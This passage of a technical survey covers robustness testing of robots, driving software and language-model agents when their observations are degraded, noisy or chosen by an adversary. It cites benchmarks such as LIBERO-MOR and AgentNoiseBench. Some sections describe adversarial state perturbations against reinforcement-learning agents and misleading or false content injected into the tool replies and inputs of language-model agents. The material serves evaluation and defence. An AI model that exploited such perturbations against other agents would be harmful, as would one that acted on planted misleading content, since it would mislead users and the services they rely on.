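If the robot's success rate is 90% without dust and 80% with it, ψ can be as low as 10%, which happens when the robot never succeeds with dust in a trial it fails without dust. If the matching has no effect, ψ is 26%. The formula gives 56 pairs for a ψ of 10%, 96 for 14% (as in the table) and 197 for 26%. A small pilot will give a rough estimate of ψ.

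Graded scores further reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a performance gap that took 80 trials to establish when each was scored as a success or failure, and 18 when scored on a continuous measure of progress. Stopping early also reduces the number of trials, but it requires a statistical test designed for it, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Someone who checks an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first significant result will find differences that don't exist.

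Repeating a scene adds less information than testing a new one. If 20 scenes run 10 times each and the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 trials give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Treating them as 200 independent trials makes the error bars 57% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. It corrects for this by resampling whole questions, with all their variants, when estimating the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the same correction.

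Testing many faults raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten faults at five severities make 50 comparisons, and on average two or three will be significant at the 5% level even if no fault has any effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons and applies them to every comparison, including those a tester might prefer not to report.

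A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. In Lee and Zhang's experiment, success was 60% on clean input and between 50% and 66% in the conditions they discuss. With 50 tasks, all ten confidence intervals for the change in success included zero. They rightly do not treat this as evidence of no effect. To claim that a fault does no real harm, a tester must choose a tolerable drop in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points at 90% success, that takes about 450 independent trials per condition, even if the true drop is zero.

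### Finding the cause by substitution

Two substitutions help to find the reason for a drop in success rate. The tester can keep the same policy and replace the degraded observations with the true state, or keep the degraded observations and replace the policy with one that makes nearly the best possible use of them.

| | True state | Degraded observations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own policy | 92% | 61% |
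| Near-optimal policy | 98% | 85% |

The near-optimal policy loses 13 points, an estimate of the unavoidable loss. The robot's own policy loses 31, so the degradation also causes 18 points of avoidable loss. Better software could raise the robot from 61% to 85% with its current sensor, while a perfect sensor would raise it to 92% with its current software.

A near-optimal policy is seldom available outside small problems. A retrained agent or a skilled person can stand in for it, but if the stand-in uses the degraded observations badly, the test will overestimate the unavoidable loss. Substituting perfect detections can also skew the results, because a planner trained on jittery ones may do worse than it should with unfamiliar input.

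*MoDitector* (2025) used substitution on a driving system in the CARLA simulator. It attributed each failure to one module, then reran the scenario, replacing that module's output with correct output from the moment the error began. This prevented 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception and 100% of those attributed to planning or control. However, the "correct" output for planning and control was immediate braking, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause. A stricter check would also correct a module that was not to blame and confirm that the crash still happens.

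Comparing an agent's outputs with reference outputs takes less compute than rerunning the agent, but it is a weaker test because some of the errors it finds will have made no difference to the outcome. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses this method to locate errors in what a navigation agent perceives, remembers, plans and decides. Some of the reference outputs come from an expert model.

### When an opponent chooses the errors

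Unlike dust, a burglar or a network intruder might target the robot's weak points, which can reduce performance far more. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the observations of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Its average reward was 3,168 with clean observations, 2,915 (92% of the clean reward) with random noise, and 734 (23%) with noise of the same maximum size chosen to do damage.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the problem its formal treatment, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one ingredient to an ordinary decision process: for each true state *s*, a set B(s) of false states that the opponent may show the agent. The agent acts on the false state, while the environment moves on from the true one. A POMDP can't describe this, because its observation probabilities are fixed, whereas the opponent adapts to the agent's policy π. The worst-case value of a fixed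 policy satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The opponent picks the false state ŝ that leads to the worst result for the agent, given how the agent will react to it. Repeating the calculation converges on the worst-case value, so a tester can compute it exactly for a small problem.

Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose that the right action is "left" in one state and "right" in another, and the opponent can swap them. A predictable agent that trusts what it sees is then always wrong, while one that tosses a coin is right half of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a randomised policy can beat every predictable one, and that there may be no single memoryless policy that is best from every state. They also proved that the loss is at most

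2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

where R_max is the largest reward and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false state can cause. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. It is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little.

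Later work has mostly made the opponent stronger or given the agent a memory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an opponent and an agent in turn. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that even an agent with memory may have no policy that is best from every starting state. They offer the first algorithm that finds a policy within a chosen margin of the best when the probability of each starting state is given.

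In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) ran a kind of substitution test on one defence. The defended agent lists every state that its history allows and takes the action with the best worst case. It reasons this way in both training and use. The researchers kept the learned action values, swapped only the decision rule, and found that most of the protection came from applying the rule during use. In a small grid world, the same rule was overly cautious when there was no opponent, so a test of such a defence also needs runs without an opponent.

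The usual B(s) allows only small changes to each number or pixel. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that recent defences withstand such changes even when the limit is generous. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand an attacker who changes what an image depicts. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may exist. A simpler attack on the hopping robot left it with a reward of 1,799, so a tester who tried only that attack would have reported 57% retained performance instead of 23%. Testers without access to the agent's internals can develop an attack on a substitute agent, because the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks often carry over from one learning algorithm to another.

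Adaptive stress testing, described in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022), is a useful compromise between testing with random errors and testing with worst-case ones. It uses a learning program to search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. For the warehouse robot, it would find ordinary combinations that nobody thought to script, such as dust, delay and a turning forklift.

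### Common mistakes and their traces

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The fault never reached the agent | Actions match the reference run step for step |
| The task doesn't need the information | The blind agent scores as well as the reference |
| The task has become unsolvable | All agents, and people, fail at the same severity |
| The severities are too far apart | Nearly the whole fall lies between two neighbouring levels |
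| The test drops frames independently, but real losses come in bursts | Good test scores, with field failures during long gaps |
| Repeated runs count as independent | Runs of the same scene nearly always end alike |
| There are too few trials | The score goes up and down as severity rises |
| The tester reports only the largest of many drops | One bad result with normal neighbours, which vanishes on a rerun |
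| The opponent is too weak | More search keeps lowering the score |

Two control runs catch several of these problems early. The first compares two batches of reference runs. If that comparison shows a drop, the test is at fault, for example because the software that injects the degradation alters the input even at severity zero. The second applies a change certain to do harm, such as covering the robot's camera. If the score doesn't fall, the test can't detect anything milder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses both controls for a related purpose.

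## Test results for cars and robot arms

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran many variations of a test of braking software on public recordings of real drives. In one test, doubling the width and height of the camera image changed the score of the braking decision in only 8% of frames, and the decision got worse in two-fifths of those.

### What a sharper image does for a braking decision

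Pham Cong and Luong used a neural network called YOLOv8s to find the objects in each frame. They ran it twice on every frame, at image widths of 320 and 640 pixels, so that only the resolution differed. A simple braking controller then takes the list of objects, estimates each object's position, and keeps those within 80 metres that overlap a strip 2.4 metres wide in front of the car. It calculates how hard the car must brake to stop two metres behind the most pressing one. If the required braking is below 1 m/s², the car holds its speed. If it is between 1 and 3.5 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², and if it is higher, the car brakes at 6 m/s².

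The same calculation on the true objects gives the braking that the scene requires. The loss for the frame is

loss = shortfall² + 0.12 × excess² + 0.02 × change in command

where the shortfall or excess is the gap between the car's braking and the requirement. A shortfall of 8 m/s² or more adds another 6. The *decision value* of the sharper image is the loss at 320 pixels minus the loss at 640 pixels, so it is negative when the sharper image leads to a worse decision.

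Two of the frames contain a bus that the detector misses at 320 pixels and finds at 640. In one, the bus is in the car's path, and the car correctly slows down when the detector finds it. If the scene required braking at exactly 2.5 m/s², the penalty for holding speed would have been 2.5² = 6.25.

In the other frame the bus is outside the car's path, but with the sharper image the controller wrongly places it inside. The car brakes unnecessarily at 6 m/s², for a loss of 0.12 × 6² + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44. At 320 pixels the car correctly drives on, with a loss of 0. The decision value of the sharper image is therefore −4.44, even though it gives a more complete list of objects.

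| Recordings and driving software | Frames | Frames where the loss changed | Share of these made worse | Loss removed by sharpening every frame | Loss removed by an ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 3,376 | 273 | 39.6% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| nuScenes, all 850 scenes, braking | 34,149 | 2,893 | 46.9% | 1.1% | 31.4% |
| KITTI, braking | 8,008 | 2,075 | 34.2% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
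| KITTI, path planner | 8,008 | 678 | 48.4% | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed planner | 1,440 | 45 | 44.4% | 9.8% | 14.7% |

The ideal selector can sharpen at most 20% of the frames and chooses them with hindsight, so no real car could use it. On the 850 scenes, it removed 31% of the braking loss by sharpening only 4.5% of the frames, because sharpening the others would not have helped. In all the settings where the software had to estimate positions itself, between 34% and 62% of the upgrades that changed the loss increased it.

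Reducing the image from 640 pixels to 320, as a cheaper camera might, raises the total braking loss by about 20% on the 85 scenes and roughly doubles it on KITTI. On all 850 scenes, the best estimate is a rise of about 1%, but the 95% interval is wide, ranging from 17% less loss at 640 pixels than at 320 to 18% more.

Lower image resolution often has only a small effect on an agent's decisions because the objects that matter most are close and therefore large in the image. On the nuPlan recordings, the detector found 29% of objects at 320 pixels and 42% at 640, but within 10 metres it found 65% at either resolution.

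### Where the harm comes from

A detector upgrade can make many decisions worse and still reduce the total loss. Even swapping a detector for another of equal quality should make about half of the changed decisions worse, because the two make different mistakes. Pham Cong and Luong tried two such swaps, and 45.5% and 52.4% of the changed decisions got worse. With three clearly better detectors, the share was still 41–44%, but the total loss fell by 31–37%. The size of the improvements and mistakes therefore matters much more than their number.

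Most of the harmful upgrades caused the detector to report an object that wasn't there. In a version of the nuScenes braking test in which the controller received the true positions of correctly detected objects, it reacted to a new false object in 76% of the harmed frames. In 6% of those frames, the detector newly found an object that the car needed to brake for. Among the frames that improved, 29% involved a reaction to a new false object and 62% included a newly found object that required braking. When the controller used its own position estimates, tuning the detector's confidence threshold separately for each resolution reduced the share of harmed frames only slightly, from about 40% to 36–38%.

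Position errors also matter, and they were nearly the whole problem for the KITTI path planner, which chooses both speed and sideways movement. When the planner received the true positions of correctly detected objects, the harmed share fell from 48.4% to 3.0%. Sharpening every frame removed 68% of the loss with the true positions, but only 13% without them.

Under Blackwell's theorem, an agent that makes the best use of its information can't do worse with more of it. Pham Cong and Luong give three reasons why these results don't contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns averages, whereas a decision value belongs to a single frame. The new list of objects replaces the old one instead of adding to it. And the list is acted on by a fixed rule, not by a decision-maker that combines both lists in the best way. The 320-pixel image is roughly a coarsened version of the 640-pixel one, but the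 same isn't true of their lists of objects. In the terms used for the single-obstacle car, any rise in the total loss after sharpening is avoidable.

The original scoring rule seems to partly explain why sharpening every frame showed no reliable overall benefit. The rule treats every object in the car's path as something to stop behind, even a vehicle moving at the same speed. In more than three-quarters of the frames that called for hard braking, the object was moving, and the human driver had seldom braked. Pham Cong and Luong therefore repeated the 850-scene test with a rule under which the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. The harmed share stayed at 47%, but sharpening every frame now removed 7.0% of the loss, with an interval from 2.8% to 11.1%.

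They also tested how well the controller worked with out-of-date detections. On 228 nuScenes scenes, it reused the objects detected half a second earlier, shifted to allow for the car's own movement. Running the detector again removed only 2.0% of the loss (interval −3.3% to 8.1%), and about half of the changed decisions got worse. Detections half a second old therefore worked about as well as new ones for this controller, but much older ones did not. Running the detector on about a fifth of the frames removed 27–32% of the loss compared with running it on every eleventh frame, or once every five and a half seconds.

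### From single decisions to whole drives

These scores all measure single decisions. Each frame's decision value assumes the same scene and previous action, whichever image the controller receives, so it leaves out the consequences of braking or not braking. For example, a needless stop might cause a rear-end collision, or the car might correct its mistake in the next frame.

Pham Cong and Luong checked whether the single-frame results hold over longer stretches of driving. In one simulator, they gave the PDM-Closed planner the sharper detections for one step and then followed the car for eight seconds. The eight-second safety score changed in 70 runs, and in 57% of these it moved in the direction the single-frame score had predicted. The interval, from 41% to 73%, includes 50%, so the prediction may be no better than chance. In the CARLA simulator, a car using low-resolution detections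 scored 4.2 points lower over complete routes than one given the true objects. Doubling the resolution recovered 0.9 of those points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5.

A planner's score on individual plans can improve while its driving gets worse. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, trained a planner further to raise this score. The score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but the planner's success rate in simulated driving fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. Its plans began about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. That barely affects the score of one plan, but the error accumulates when the car makes a new plan every half second.

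### Two planners that received the true objects

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of a car's failure rate comes from perception. They recorded a 51-minute drive through a city centre and rebuilt it as a simulation. Two planners then drove through 16-second events in the simulation. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner is a neural network trained on recorded driving. An event counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and didn't stall.

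Each planner received either the true objects in the cameras' view or the output of one of three detectors. The detectors came from vehicles with different cameras, and each ran once in its original form and once after adaptation to the new cameras. Detection accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Objects given to the planner | Detection accuracy | PDM-Closed succeeds | Diffusion Planner succeeds |
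|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| Detector B, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector C, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector A, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |

PDM-Closed succeeds in 82.4% of events with the best detector and would succeed in 89.7% with perfect perception. The remaining 10.3% fail even when PDM-Closed is given the true objects, so a better camera or detector would not prevent those failures. Some of them may come from the simulation, in which other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

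Better perception barely helps Diffusion Planner once the detector works at all. The planner failed in 43% of events when given the true objects, and it succeeded more often with four of the six detector versions. Replacing the planner would improve this car's driving far more, since PDM-Closed did at least 17 points better with every input.

The higher scores on detected objects might be due to chance. The events start one second apart and last sixteen seconds each, so they overlap heavily, and the drive contains at most about 190 that don't overlap. With that many independent events, a success rate near 57% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this comparison.

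PDM-Closed's success rate changes surprisingly little with detection accuracy. The original version of Detector A was nearly useless, but the planner still succeeded in 71.4% of events with it, which is 80% of its success rate when given the true objects. This is probably because many stretches of a drive require no reaction to other road users. Running the planner with no objects as input would show how many, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

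### Robot arms: LIBERO-Plus

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and many models now succeed more than 90% of the time. Two benchmarks repeat these tasks under altered conditions.

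In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one of seven factors at a time. Averaging their results over the models gives the following percentage-point drops in success rate.

| What changed | Average drop | Range over the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle of the fixed camera | 62 | 19–91 |
| Starting position of the arm | 60 | 45–88 |
| Noise and blur in the image | 40 | 10–70 |
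| Lighting | 30 | 6–72 |
| Layout of the objects | 30 | 15–61 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14–50 |
| Textures of the background | 23 | 3–65 |

Only noise and blur, and in part lighting, take detail away from the agent. A camera that has moved to one side delivers an image as sharp as before. The largest drops therefore have little to do with missing detail, and a single robustness score for all seven factors would mostly measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar views and starting positions. (The separation isn't perfect. In some trials the camera moves to twice its usual distance, which halves the size of every object in the image.)

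A second camera helped a lot. Noise and blur lowered the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, by 20 points when it had a camera on the arm's wrist and by 44 points when it didn't. Lighting changes lowered it by 11 and 27 points. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the fixed camera. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their trials, but almost every trial failed when both cameras were blacked out.

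Some of the apparent robustness came from models that weren't using the information. On one group of ten tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. The models also failed much more often when the target object had moved than when extra objects were added around it, which suggests they had learned where the target usually is.

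The benchmark sorts its 10,030 test tasks into five levels of difficulty based on how often four models succeed, rather than on a physical quantity such as the width of the blur. Success therefore falls from level to level partly because of how the levels are defined, and nobody can measure the level of a real workplace.

### Robot arms: LIBERO-MOR

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines many of its faults in physical units. It tests seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of fault, each at three fixed severities. Ten faults affect the camera image, three the arm's readings of its own position, four the instruction, three the execution of commands and two the scene. Each model ran every task five times at each setting, with matched runs in the reference condition, for 93,800 runs in total.

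Success rates fell from 79–97% in the reference condition to 40–63% on average over all the faults. Models that did about equally well in the reference condition declined by different amounts. AVA-VLA fell from 95.0% to 49.7%, and CogACT fell from 94.0% to 58.3%. Their original one-point difference was only two runs in 200. Camera faults explain about a third of the final gap between the two, while faults in the position readings and faults in the instruction each explain roughly a quarter. With one irrelevant clause added to the instruction, AVA-VLA succeeded in only 1.5% of its runs.

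Covering part of the image did the most harm on average. The models retained 32.7% of their reference performance when a random shape hid 10%, 20% or 40% of the view. They retained 39.1% with random errors in the reported position of the gripper, and 47.7% with delayed commands. A delayed command has the same effect as an old observation, because the arm acts on a view of the scene that is several steps out of date. Every model did worse as the delay grew from one step to five.

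The table gives success rates for five of the models, at the mild, medium and strong setting of each fault.

| Model | Reference | Out-of-focus blur | Part of the image covered | Camera moved | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 73 / 27 / 0 | 62 / 45 / 22 | 69 / 46 / 32 | 76 / 82 / 93 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93% | 68 / 37 / 2 | 42 / 18 / 8 | 59 / 43 / 30 | 65 / 61 / 64 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95% | 67 / 64 / 47 | 57 / 42 / 21 | 63 / 46 / 29 | 72 / 79 / 82 |
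| TBD-VLA | 96% | 69 / 70 / 56 | 52 / 42 / 19 | 67 / 63 / 50 | 79 / 79 / 88 |
| UniVLA | 79% | 53 / 2 / 1 | 28 / 18 / 8 | 46 / 28 / 25 | 54 / 50 / 60 |

The ranking of the faults depends on how severe the researchers made each one. At the strong setting, blur hurt π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA more than a covered image did.

The blur results also give a rough idea of how much of the loss is avoidable. Under strong blur, π0.5 never succeeded, while TBD-VLA succeeded 56% of the time on the same tasks. If both models received the same camera views, the blurred images still contained enough information for more than half of the runs to succeed. Most of π0.5's loss came from how it used those images. The same argument doesn't apply to the covered image, because all of the models did badly with it. They may all be using the visible part poorly, or the hidden part may be necessary. Having a person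 look at the same masked images could help determine which.

Chen and colleagues use "missing position readings" to describe several different faults. At the mild setting, the model sometimes receives the previous, stale reading. At the medium and strong settings, it receives zeros, which represent a specific false position rather than a missing reading. TBD-VLA's success rate fell from 68% at the mild setting to 0.5% at the strong one, while π0.5's stayed at about 70%. TBD-VLA might do much better if its input marked the reading as missing.

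Even faults that should hardly matter lowered scores sharply, which is hard to explain. Saving the image as a JPEG at quality 90, a change most people wouldn't notice, lowered the scores of six of the models by 22 to 34 points. Slightly altering the objects' weight and friction, which doesn't change the image, lowered the scores of five of them by 25 to 33 points. Each of the 22 mild faults lowered π0.5's score by at least 21 points. A hidden difference between the reference runs and the others could explain this pattern, but it would have to leave the runs with five extra objects unaffected, since π0.5 reached 93% in those. Every run also ends after 220 steps, so a model that is merely too slow to finish by then counts as having failed.

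Sending unaltered images through the fault-injection software as a control would help to find the cause, but Chen and colleagues report no such run. Without that control, the change from the mild to the strong setting is safer evidence than the drop from the reference condition. By that measure, π0.5 lost 73 points to blur, 41 to a covered image, 15 to compression, 4 to random noise and none to changes in brightness.

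### An unfamiliar view is not a poor one

Changes of viewpoint greatly reduce performance in both benchmarks, but a better sensor wouldn't help, because the information is still in the image. The model fails because it learned from a camera in a different place. Further training can prevent some of this loss. After Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs under varied conditions, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With noisy and blurred images, it rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. The extra training used the same kinds of change as the test, so these figures may overstate the benefit.

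One of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.041 on a new car with five cameras. The images were good, but the cameras sat 20 to 30 centimetres higher than the original ones, had a different field of view and delivered frames five times as often. The researchers re-rendered the images to match the original cameras, corrected for the height and updated the detector's memory at its original rate. Accuracy rose to 0.420 without retraining or better cameras.

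### Simulated faults and real weather

Simulated faults are useful for comparing agents and finding their weak points, but there is little evidence that they predict success rates in real rain, dirt or glare. Neither robot benchmark compares its simulated faults with real ones, and Chen and colleagues leave trials on real robots to future work. Their list of faults includes splashes of water, milk, coffee and juice on the lens, but no fog, rain or sun shining into the camera. Changing the brightness of a scene is a poor substitute for glare, because glare can hide part of the scene.

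Simulated errors can differ greatly from real ones even in clear weather. On the nuPlan recordings, Pham Cong and Luong compared their detector's real output with a statistical imitation based on its results on KITTI. The imitation predicted that doubling the resolution would raise the share of objects found by 34 percentage points, but the real increase was 12. For one planner, the imitation changed the safety score in 47 of 1,440 situations, while the real detections changed it in 5. For PDM-Closed, the figures were 70 and 45. Relying on the imitation would have greatly overestimated how much the first planner depends on image detail.

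The nuScenes results also changed when the test included real darkness and rain. On the first 85 scenes, which include no night or rain, the sharper image removed 16.5% of the braking loss. On the full set of 850, which includes 99 night scenes and 165 in rain, the net benefit almost disappeared. The eight scenes with the most influence on the total were all at night. The added scenes also come mostly from a different city, so darkness may not be the whole explanation. But lowering the resolution of daytime images would not have revealed the problem.

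Bad weather also brings several faults at once. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and found that performance was consistently lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. For example, if one fault leaves 80% of the reference performance and another leaves 60%, independent effects would leave 48%. Testing one fault at a time will therefore tend to overestimate performance on a wet night.

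Zhu and colleagues tested whether their simulator's images were good enough by giving a planner real frames and simulated versions of the same frames. The planner made the same choice between going and stopping in 99.0% of cases, and the ends of its four-second paths differed by a median of 15 centimetres. Researchers could test simulated dirt in the same way, by photographing a scene through a clean lens and a dirty one, adding simulated dirt to the clean photograph, and comparing the agent's actions on the two dirty images.

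## Test results for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a request, then repeatedly calls a software tool or acts on a screen and reads the result, until it marks the task as finished. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as an airline's booking system, a website or a folder of program code. Its observations are tool replies, web pages, files and screenshots. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the program that runs it supplies a record of earlier steps, often shortened.

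Suppose that an agent is booking a work trip.

| | Coarse | Incomplete | Wrong | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | "Morning flight", with no time | The list of flights breaks off halfway | An economy ticket appears as first class | The seat count is an hour old |
| Web page | A button's label, but not where it leads | Rows that load only on scrolling | A price under the wrong hotel | The page as it was before a pop-up opened |
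| File | A summary of the travel policy | The first 200 lines only | A typing error in the spending limit | Last year's policy |
| Screenshot | Shrunk until a 3 looks like an 8 | Nothing from below the visible area | A half-loaded page with last week's dates in the form | Taken before the last click took effect |
| Record of earlier steps | A long error message cut to "failed" | Only the last 15 steps | A failed booking noted as done | A price from step 3, still there at step 30 |

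### Five kinds of bad tool reply

AgentNoiseBench, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, adds faults, or noise, to existing tests of tool-using agents. In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation includes, and the airline's tool should reply that it is an economy ticket with one bag. The table shows what the agent receives instead under each kind of noise, alongside GPT-5.2's success rate on separate customer-service tasks for a retailer.

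| Noise | Reply about the suitcases | GPT-5.2's success, retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Economy, one bag | 73% |
| Failed call | "Service unavailable" | 35% |
| Incomplete reply | One bag, cabin missing | 41% |
| Wrong facts | First class, three bags | 50% |
| Misleading content | One bag, plus a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free | 55% |
| Irrelevant padding | One bag, among timestamps and log numbers | 67% |

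Failed calls lowered the average score the most, to 0.31. Padding removes no information, so any loss it causes is avoidable.

Some of the detailed figures look unreliable. In one group of tasks, each of the 16 models has the same score with padded replies as with clean ones, to the decimal place. On one set of search questions, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo have identical results in every condition. These look like copying errors, so the breakdown by kind of noise deserves less trust than the overall scores.

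Wang and colleagues tuned this noise to do as much damage as possible to one strong agent (they name OpenAI's o3) while keeping each task solvable. It is hard to keep a task solvable when the noise introduces wrong facts. An agent that calls a tool once and reads "three bags" has no way to know that the answer is one, so the task is solvable only if a second call or another tool gives the true number.

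Because a success also requires every step to be valid, an agent that believes "three bags" and later corrects itself still fails.

### Retained performance with noisy tools

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, counting several twice because they were tested with extended reasoning ("thinking") both on and off. Most date from 2025. The tasks came from two sets of simulated service work, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and two sets of questions that require searching several documents. Each model tried each task four times. These are some of the τ²-bench scores, where 1 is perfect.

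| Model | Clean tools | Noisy tools | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.73 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 0.81 | 0.61 | 75% |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | 0.75 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.87 | 0.56 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.53 | 0.28 | 53% |

Qwen3-Max clearly scored highest with clean tools, but with noisy ones it fell behind GPT-5.2 and scored about the same as three other agents. Someone choosing an agent by clean scores alone would have picked the one that lost the most points. The gaps of 0.01 among Qwen3-Max and those three agents are too small to mean anything, especially since the test used only a quarter of the τ²-bench tasks.

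Noise from users, such as vague or contradictory requests, did less harm than noise from tools, and GPT-5.2 still scored 0.72. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use common sense to interpret a badly worded request, but has no other evidence about the environment when a tool's reply is missing or wrong.

They also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, because thinking models often treat noise as a clue and build an elaborate argument on it. In the τ²-bench tests with noisy tools, however, five of the seven models that ran in both modes retained more of their performance with thinking on. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share retained rose from 68% to 78%.

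The noise was tuned to o3's weaknesses, which should have put o3 at a disadvantage. Yet o3 retained a larger share of its τ²-bench performance than any other model, so its lead is probably real and might be larger under neutral noise. The tuning could have helped o3, however, if o3's own successes were used as evidence that a task was still solvable, because the procedure would then have discarded the noise that o3 can't handle.

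For the other models, the effect is harder to guess. GPT-5.2 comes from the same developer as o3 and may share some of its weaknesses, while Qwen3-Max may have different ones that this noise misses. Repeating the tuning against two or three other agents would show whether the ranking holds. The models also didn't receive identical replies, because the noise generator they shared responded to the calls each agent made.

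For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the start or the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they act confidently on whatever information they have gathered.

### Irrelevant material and poor guidance

NoisyBench adds unhelpful text to the agent's observation without removing anything. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) took 11 existing tests and added either a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. An agent that made the best use of its input would ignore all three. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on four of the tests.

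| Added material | Questions about several documents | Contest mathematics | Retail tasks with tools | Airline tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 88 | 75 | 52 |
| Random document | 81 | 81 | 70 | 40 |
| Random chat history | 83 | 83 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard negative | 33 | 83 | 25 | 44 |

The mathematics score barely changed, perhaps because the problem contains everything the model needs. The retail score fell by two-thirds with a hard negative and by almost half with a stranger's chat history. A tool task counts as a success only if every attempt succeeds, so the score exaggerates such drops if each task is attempted more than once. With four independent attempts, a fall in the success rate per attempt from 90% to 70% would lower the score from 66% to 24%.

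NoisyBench reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The 80.6% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that was far from the state of the art, and it depends heavily on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. This model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the fall in the average. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores drops by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop is 38% with the harmonic mean and 29% with the ordinary one, which is still a large loss from text that a careful reader would skip.

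Lee and colleagues gave models tools, including a document search and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean input but made them worse on noisy input. The agents tended to trust whatever they read, and early mistakes became input to later steps. The irrelevant text also led some agents to keep calling the search tool, which returned more irrelevant text.

Agents often get advice as well as facts, for example from a manual, a recorded demonstration or notes from earlier runs. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests what happens when this advice is incomplete, out of date or meant for a different situation. MIRAGE generates navigation, cooking and game environments and varies both the environment and the guidance, so a tester can give an agent in one kitchen a manual that is accurate for another. It also includes web tasks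 with vague or noisy instructions taken from demonstrations. The paper reports critical failure modes in current agents. Outdated advice is a particularly awkward form of staleness because even an agent that sees its current environment perfectly has to notice that the advice conflicts with what it sees and decide which to believe.

### One web page in three forms

Developers can show an agent a web page as a screenshot, as the HTML code that a browser builds the page from, or as an *accessibility tree*, which is an outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and form fields that browsers provide for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a Wikipedia home page in all three forms. The HTML includes the address that the "Home" link leads to, but the tree only identifies it as a clickable link called "Home".

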